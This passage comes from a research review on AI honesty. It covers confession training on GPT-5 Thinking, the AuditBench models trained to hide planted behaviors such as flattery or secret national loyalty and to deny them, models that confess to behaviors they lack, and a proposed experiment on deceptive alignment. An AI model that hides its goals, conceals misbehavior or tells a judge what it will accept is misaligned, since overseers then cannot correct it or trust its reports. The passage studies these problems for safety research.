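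Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of its misbehavior that it hid depends on how often it misbehaved, and would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the cases and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth.

The researchers attribute many of the missed confessions to the model not realizing that it had done anything wrong. They also report that training made confessions only modestly more honest, so much of the low rate seems to come from a tendency that GPT-5 Thinking already had.

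For that reason, the experiment provides little evidence about whether honesty is easier to learn. It measures how often a model confesses when the reward favors confession. To compare how hard the two behaviors are to learn, researchers would have to train a second model to give false but convincing reports and see whether it learned more slowly. The assumption also depends on the judge. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, a model scores best by confessing what the judge will accept as true, which brings back the problem of the human simulator.

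### Models with planted secrets

Ordinary misbehavior is also easier to confess than a goal that the model has reason to protect. Researchers have tested confessions on models with more lasting secrets, but they had to plant those secrets themselves. *AuditBench* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and then trained it not to admit this when asked. Afterward the model confessed less often, including in response to 50 prompts it had not seen in training. Concealment, like honesty, can therefore spread to questions that training did not cover.

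Some evidence points the other way. *Split Personality Training* cites Li and colleagues (2025), who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives, which the training had not covered.

Models can fail to confess to behaviors they have, and can confess to ones they don't. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that confession rates for 14 planted behaviors varied greatly with the behavior and the wording of the question. A comparison model with no planted behavior made a specific and alarming confession that matched nothing in its training. A researcher who rewards confessions without knowing which behaviors the model has may get a model that makes them up.

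Experiments in which researchers train a model to keep a secret show that a network can learn to conceal something and that training for honesty can sometimes undo this. They can't show how likely concealment is to arise on its own, because the researchers trained the model to do it.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments tests the case Hubinger and his critics disagree about, in which a model hides its goal throughout training by behaving well and so earns the same rewards as an honest model. The misaligned models they studied either earned their rewards by misbehaving or learned to conceal something because researchers rewarded concealment.

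Soligo and colleagues' method could be adapted to test this more directly. Researchers could train two adapters for the same model to give the same answers on a set of questions. With one, honesty would be a goal in itself, and with the other, the model would reason that answering honestly for now serves a different goal. Researchers could then compare how large a change each adapter needs and how well that change withstands noise, and see whether further training turns one adapter into the other.

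The result would depend on how the researchers built the deceptive model. A poorly designed one might need large changes to the parameters and break easily, while training without their intervention might find a better one. The researchers would also need a way to check that the deceptive model was pursuing its goal rather than reciting the reasoning they had taught it, and they couldn't determine this from its answers in training.
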